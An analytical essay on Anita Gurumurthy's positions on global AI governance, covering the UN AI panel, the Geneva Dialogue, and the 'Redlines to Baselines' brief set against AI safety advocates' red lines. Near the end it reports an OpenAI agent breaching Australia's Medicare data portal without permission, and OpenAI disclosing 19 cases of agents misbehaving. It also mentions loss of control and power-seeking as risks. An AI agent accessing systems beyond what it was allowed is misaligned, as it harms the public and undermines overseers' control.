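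Excluding company staff might have changed less than the Forum hoped. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel's first report relied heavily on evidence from AI developers and people close to them, even though it criticised developers for assessing their own systems. A panel of only professors would have had the same problem. Tucker and colleagues also think the report gave far more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to inequality and the harms of existing systems. They link this emphasis to the research interests of some prominent members, but such interests need not come from working for a company. The panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, for instance, is a university professor who also helps run LawZero, a non-profit.

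States can compromise the panel's independence too. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. The resolution didn't explain how the panel would set its working methods. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text.

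### What the Forum asked of Geneva

The Forum's May 2026 submission asked the first Dialogue to reject voluntary safety commitments, accept the need for binding standards, and adopt a precautionary approach. This would mean mandatory risk assessments before high-risk systems are released and audits afterwards, under an independent mechanism.

The Forum also asked for a multistakeholder advisory group in which "all stakeholder constituencies" could comment on the main outcomes. It named the informal sounding board of the UN's 2025 internet review as a model, though Chami had worried that the board might reinforce dominant views. The request doesn't directly contradict Gurumurthy's position, because an advisory group need not share in decisions. But "all" presumably includes business, and the submission doesn't explain how the group would keep the strongest companies from dominating it.

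The meeting in July gave the Forum part of what it wanted on development and rights. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw four areas of emerging convergence:

- AI holds promise for development, but countries need the capacity to build and govern it as well as access to it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills call for sustained investment and cooperation.
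- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so international cooperation and multistakeholder engagement are both necessary.

Binding standards, precaution and differentiated responsibilities are not among them. Nor is a public financing mechanism, although CADE reports calls for more investment in computing. At the end of July, before the co-chairs published their summary, the five coalitions were still asking them to include precaution and a list of AI uses that states should ban or suspend. The coalitions also complained that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly.

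The next round is closer to Gurumurthy's model because governments would agree on the outcome, though it would not be law. Under the resolution, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, taking other stakeholders' contributions into account. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* names the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as the co-chairs. The results will feed into a review of the Compact in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

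António Guterres went further on 23 November 2026, when he urged states at an AI safety summit in Barbados to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. The next day he told the Security Council that the companies that build AI must be held accountable. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which in his view earned trust because governments held their makers to account.

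This is much nearer to Gurumurthy's position than the Guterres plan she criticised in 2022. Differences remain, particularly over funding. Participants in Barbados proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies jointly give countries access to computing power, whereas she wants public finance. Guterres can't compel states to act, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the deadline.

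### When governments repress, refuse or delay

Strong public authority appeals only to those who trust it, and the United States objected to the UN panel on roughly these grounds. According to the Inquirer, the US representative said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies," and warned that authoritarian regimes might influence such bodies and impose "controlled surveillance societies".

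Gurumurthy has a partial reply. IT for Change wants liability for states as well as firms, and the South Centre article calls for "equal zeal" against the abuse of market power without objecting to limits on state surveillance. The Forum wants UN human rights bodies to monitor AI after governments and companies start using it. These bodies can embarrass a repressive government, but they generally can't force it to stop.

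A democratic government can also decline to regulate. India's IT ministry published AI governance guidelines in November 2025 that rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, with no new AI law for now. One of their principles is "innovation over restraint". Industry influence may have contributed, but an elected government might also choose this because it wants investment and fears falling behind. An academic, Balaraman Ravindran, chaired the committee that drafted the guidelines, and he now sits on the UN panel.

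India's choice creates a tension in Gurumurthy's position, because she defends the policy autonomy of developing countries and also rejects voluntary rules. The Forum says in its submission that when developing countries are under pressure to catch up, powerful countries "arm-twist" them into bad digital agreements. This may well describe a small country that depends on foreign loans, but it's less convincing for India. Neither her 2024 essays on the Compact nor the Forum's two submissions explain what should happen when an elected government freely chooses light regulation.

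She is more candid about how slow the UN is. The South Centre article concedes that a binding agreement on new human rights in data and AI is unlikely soon and that negotiations would probably be long, so it supports advice and non-binding guidance in the meantime. In October, Gurumurthy and Chami made two reasonable points that no timetable can fully reconcile: the Compact had needed much more time for deliberation, and governments couldn't wait too long to respond to new technology.

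A powerful state's refusal to join is a harder problem than slowness. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound rich countries and spared developing ones, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. An AI treaty built on differentiated responsibilities would invite the same reaction from the United States, which has the most important AI companies. Gurumurthy and her co-authors blame the United States for the failure of enhanced cooperation, but that doesn't solve the problem. Willing states could still make safety rules a condition of selling AI in their markets, as the EU does, without American consent. The 2024 essays don't develop this option.

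Even binding laws can be delayed. The EU's AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for many duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Gurumurthy's essays and the Forum's submissions predate the amendment and do not address it.

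Gurumurthy could answer that legislators had to pass the delay openly and set new dates, whereas a company can drop a pledge whenever it likes. That is an advantage, but it does little for someone whom a hiring system wrongly rejects before the duties begin. The same amendment gave most companies more time but banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of people, from 2 December 2026, giving their makers about four months.

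## Where she agrees and disagrees with AI safety advocates

A red line is a use, behaviour or condition of AI that governments should never permit. The EU's ban on nudification apps is one example. Gurumurthy and many people who work on AI safety want more red lines, but they disagree about what the lines should forbid. AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether people misuse them or the systems act in ways nobody intended. The two sides also misread each other, partly because "AI safety" covers both companies that set their own limits and campaigners who want the law to bind those companies.

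### Three accounts of the danger

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, in which a company names dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them and promises stronger protections as a model approaches them. The best argument for these frameworks is that developers see a model before anyone else does and can act while legislators are still drafting laws. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on its model Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In an amended securities filing of November 2026, it said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models, without waiting for evidence from current ones. But a company can also loosen its own rules. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements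 if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

In their March 2026 essay for Bot Populi, Gurumurthy and Chami call the frameworks that companies promised in Seoul "empty promises that did not see the light of day". This is wrong, since Anthropic, OpenAI and others published theirs. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a summary by the non-profit The Future Society of a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, offers a more useful response. One of the meeting's recommendations was that regulators should measure whether companies follow their own frameworks.

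Safety campaigners want governments to set the limits on AI. In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026, a deadline they look certain to miss. More than 300 prominent people signed, including the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The campaign's examples of possible red lines include AI control of nuclear launches, mass surveillance and the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can attack critical infrastructure, though it endorses no fixed list.

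Their best argument is about irreversible harm. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay by the campaign's supporters on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that fines and liability come too late if people have irreversibly lost control of a system. Developers should therefore have to show in advance that a system won't cross a red line, just as the operator of a nuclear plant must show that it has a very low chance of failure before starting it. The supporters admit that developers of many current language models "probably" could not do this, so their rule, taken literally, would keep much of today's AI off the market.

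Gurumurthy thinks the danger lies in who owns the production of AI and how they organise it. She co-wrote the introduction to *Towards Regenerative AI* (Shobhit S., Nayyar and Vaidya, February 2026), a report from a two-day meeting in Bengaluru. She argues there that the few firms that control AI's main inputs also determine what counts as innovation. Governments then buy systems they can't properly examine, and poorer countries' dependence on foreign suppliers affects which regulations seem feasible.

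If a welfare office runs on one foreign company's model, a regulator with the legal power to switch the model off can't do so without stopping welfare payments. Safety advocates therefore have good reason to care about market structure, because a government that can't do without a supplier will struggle to enforce a red line against it. The Future Society found the same problem. Participants in the London meeting listed lobbying and threats to withdraw services among the obstacles to red lines.

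### Redlines to Baselines

On 18 February 2026, during the New Delhi summit, IT for Change and its partners held a roundtable called "AI Governance from the South: Redlines to Baselines". Gurumurthy conceived and designed it with Chami, Sadhana Sanjay and Shobhit S., and was one of 49 listed participants. Shobhit S. and Sanjay drew on the discussions of four groups to write the resulting brief, *AI Governance from the South* (2026), which came out in April.

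Shobhit S. and Sanjay use "baseline" to mean a condition on labour, ecology, markets or accountability that AI must meet throughout its production and use. Safety campaigners' red lines prohibit particular uses, capabilities or behaviours. Shobhit S. and Sanjay include some of these prohibitions, such as a ban on autonomous weapons, but they also treat a breach of a baseline as a red line. A harmless product could therefore be unacceptable because of how a company made it.

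The brief contains 22 numbered sets of baselines, and all but one, on ecological damage across borders, come with at least one red line. These four give an idea of the range:

| Theme | Baseline | Red line |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | Fair access to computing power, large datasets and skilled people | Exclusive control of these inputs that shuts out new developers |
| Labour | Limits on workers' exposure to harmful material, psychological care and a right to refuse harmful tasks | AI systems that depend on exposing workers to traumatic material without enforceable safeguards |
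| Ecology | Public, independently audited figures for each system's energy, water and materials | AI systems without verifiable figures |
| Democracy | Independent oversight of AI in surveillance and policing | Mass surveillance, including facial recognition and predictive policing |

The labour pair would apply, for example, to a developer that wants a filter to recognise videos of child abuse. The developer hires a contractor, which hires workers in Nairobi to watch and label examples. Under the baseline, the contractor must limit how much of this material each worker sees, provide psychological care, and let workers refuse a task without losing their livelihood. If it fails, it faces penalties, and a separate baseline makes the developer jointly liable. The red line then also bars the developer from using or selling the filter.

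Shobhit S. and Sanjay have a practical reason for attaching the penalty to the product. They report that after lawsuits and publicity about content moderators' working conditions in Kenya, Meta moved the work to Ghana and kept similar practices. Kenyan labour law doesn't apply in Ghana, but a condition on the finished product could apply wherever a company sells it. This seems to be the best argument for treating a labour standard as part of AI governance.

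The example also connects the two agendas. Participants in The Future Society's meeting wanted a red line against publicly available models that can generate child sexual abuse material. Companies often enforce such limits with filters, which may depend on the workers the labour baseline protects. Banning the filter over poor working conditions could leave children less safe, so a regulator might do better to fine the company and set a deadline for improving those conditions. This would make the baseline enforceable, though not quite as "non-negotiable" as the brief requires.

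The World Economic Forum (2025) suggests that a good red line should be well defined and measurable, and that a violation should be obviously unacceptable. The labour line meets these criteria fairly well, since an inspector can check for exposure limits and counselling. The market group's first red line does worse because it forbids structures that "entrench concentration" without specifying how much concentration is too much. A ban on platform designs that encourage "polarising" content also does worse, since it could give a government a lot of discretion over political speech.

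Safety advocates also have trouble deciding where to draw some of their own red lines. The OECD essay uses "power-seeking" as an example, because an AI system might acquire more computing power for an innocent task. Experts at the London meeting pointed out that developers already use AI to improve AI, so any limit on self-improvement may look arbitrary.

There is also a strategic objection. After the New Delhi summit, Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) urged civil society to stop addressing every issue at once and concentrate on areas where progress is realistic within two years, such as red lines for certain capabilities and uses. Twenty-two sets of baselines are hard to reconcile with that advice. But many of them could be added to ordinary labour, competition and environmental law, one country at a time, where they may be easier to win than as red lines in a global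 agreement.

### Is AI safety about speculative risks?

Shobhit S. and Sanjay argue that the emphasis on "AI safety" limits governance to "technical and often speculative risks" and neglects existing inequalities. At another session of the summit, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum also objected that people too often frame safety in technical terms, such as how models perform on benchmarks (Digital Watch, *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact*, 2026). She said that these tools matter, but that AI also does harm because of the institutions and economies in which people use it.

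The campaign for red lines is broader than the charge suggests. Its founding text warns of mass unemployment and human rights violations as well as engineered pandemics, and The Future Society lists human rights and justice among its seven areas for red lines. In July 2026, Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* called for red lines on human rights grounds alone. Still, the brief is right that the campaign pays much less attention to the wages, water and market power behind AI systems than to what those systems do and how people use them.

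The word "speculative" is harder to defend, and not only in rich countries. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu et al.), a paper from a Canadian think tank, makes the case for concern. Two days after the roundtable, researchers launched a Global South network on AI safety. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian organisation Digital Futures Lab, said at the launch that AI was spreading rapidly through critical sectors in countries with low institutional capacity, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South* (2026). Weak institutions would presumably make a serious AI failure worse.

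In practice the two movements overlap. The Future Society co-launched the Global Call and co-organised the roundtable. According to IT for Change's *AI Governance from the South* (2026), the red lines subgroup of a UNESCO network supported the roundtable. Digital Futures Lab and Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights organisation, signed the Call and sent people to the roundtable. IT for Change is not on the Call's list of signatory organisations.

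Gurumurthy might not use the word "speculative" herself, since she helped design the roundtable but didn't write the brief. On the same day, she spoke on a panel about multilateral agreement to enforce red lines, held by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. IT for Change's *Towards a Multilateral Agreement on Enforcing Red Lines* (2026) describes the theme as unacceptable risks and harms across the AI value chain. CUTS International's *THE TALK* (2026) reports that speakers contrasted catastrophic risks with gradual harms, such as manipulation and the erosion of democracy, and largely agreed that red lines should be measurable. Neither account attributes any specific remark to her.

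She comes closest to addressing AI safety advocates directly in a joint email interview with Chami, published by Kalia (2026), *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI*. They ask civil society to reject "long-termism", which they describe as "the inevitability of AI's existential risks to humanity becoming a reality". Few longtermists would describe their view this way. Longtermism is the view that the interests of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in our decisions now, and people who campaign against extinction do so because they think they can prevent it. Someone can think a catastrophe is avoidable but still likely enough to require strict laws. Gurumurthy and Chami themselves include "the rights of future generations" among the principles that should guide AI governance.

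In the same interview, they ask for red lines on AI agents, because malicious actors could use such agents to hold banking or welfare systems "under siege". They also call one-time certification of risk "partial at best and dangerous at worst", since harms often appear only after people start using a system. Participants in the London meeting likewise wanted monitoring to continue after release.

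Gurumurthy does not say in the interview or the March essay how likely she thinks people are to lose control of AI or be driven extinct by it, but she seems to take catastrophic misuse seriously and to doubt that the whole debate should centre on extinction. AlgorithmWatch, a German advocacy group, similarly acknowledges long-term risks but rejects artificial general intelligence as the sole focus. In the March essay, Gurumurthy and Chami regret that governments moved away from the principle, which they trace to the Bletchley summit, that developers must prove a model safe before deploying it. Supporters of the Global Call want much the same burden of proof, so she is closer to them on this point than the brief's language suggests.

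### Where the two positions come apart

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

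An AI agent has now gotten into a public health system without permission, so the risk is no longer speculative, although this minor breach doesn't show that a more capable system would escape control for good. The brief has a gap here, because none of its 22 sets of baselines deals with an agent that breaks into a computer system. Different ownership might not have helped, since a publicly owned laboratory could have made the same mistake.

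Gurumurthy's concern with accountability is more relevant to the three months that followed. Whatever caused the delay, the Australian public had no reliable way to find out promptly what a foreign company's agent had done to their health system. A legal duty to report such incidents within days would address both her concern and the safety advocates'. Global Partners Digital includes standardised incident reporting in its short list of achievable goals.

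A dispute between Anthropic and the US government is more awkward for her. According to Global Partners Digital, the government wanted Anthropic to allow its technology to be used for every lawful defence purpose. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government cut ties and designated the company a national security risk. The brief's red lines include both uses, so in this case a company defended those red lines against an elected government. Gurumurthy could fairly reply that one company's refusal is weak protection when the government can go to another supplier, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. But if governments are to have the final say, as she wants, the law should also protect a company that refuses to help with something dangerous.

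Strict licensing would require developers to get a government's permission before training or releasing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposes a milder system in which governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, so that they could see the most advanced systems and stop dangerous ones. Either system could reduce danger, but evidence of safety is expensive, and a university laboratory in Nairobi probably can't hire a department to produce it, as a giant company can. If only a few firms could get a licence, the policy might create the kind of exclusive control that the brief's market red line forbids.

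A high threshold would avoid much of this conflict, because the small, local models that Gurumurthy favours would fall well below it. But the threshold may not work for long. Experts at the London meeting noted that developers can find ways to get advanced capabilities from less computing power. Governments might then have to lower the threshold or test for capabilities directly, which would extend the rules to smaller developers. Public money for these developers' safety tests would help and would fit her broader case for public finance.

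IDAIS also wants access to global markets to depend on whether a country's regulations meet a global standard, as checked by an international audit. This would discourage companies from moving to places with weak rules. But for a country with no AI regulator, it could become one more condition that richer states impose, unless that country helps write the standard and gets money to meet it.

Wider access to AI creates the opposite dilemma. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* proposes a shared hub, possibly hosted on India's national supercomputers, that would give developers in partner countries computing credits and multilingual models. It also recommends a commitment to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This would spread power beyond a few companies, but users could also remove the models'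 safeguards, and nobody could recall the copies.

Sharing computing power is easier to reconcile with safety than sharing the most dangerous models. A public hub could record large jobs, as participants in The Future Society's meeting wanted computing providers to do, and refuse a project to build cyberweapons. The brief calls for "non-discriminatory" access to computing power with no exception for such projects, so it would need to add one. Safety advocates who want to restrict the most dangerous models, in turn, need to explain why the companies that built them should keep them and choose who else gets access. Gurumurthy would give that choice to a public authority, which seems right if the authority can keep the models secure.

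Some safety advocates have come to distrust corporate power through their own campaigns. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that signed the Global Call, accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53, a California law on frontier AI transparency. He alleged that the company used its legal battle with Elon Musk as a pretext to target critics, including Encode. Calvin is an interested party, but his allegations are very close to what Gurumurthy has long said about industry influence.

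A lawsuit combines the two lines of criticism most directly. On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Their legal claim relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, but they also cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, a risk the brief would probably call speculative.

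Safety advocates and critics of monopoly might both welcome a court victory, but they could judge its effects very differently, because the order would generally bind only the companies in the suit. A critic of monopoly might see this as a chance for rivals to catch up, but a safety advocate would see a serious defect, since a rival could build an equally dangerous model in another country. Even if every developer stopped, existing models would stay in use, and the labour contracts, data centres and supply deals behind them, which Gurumurthy most wants to change, would remain.
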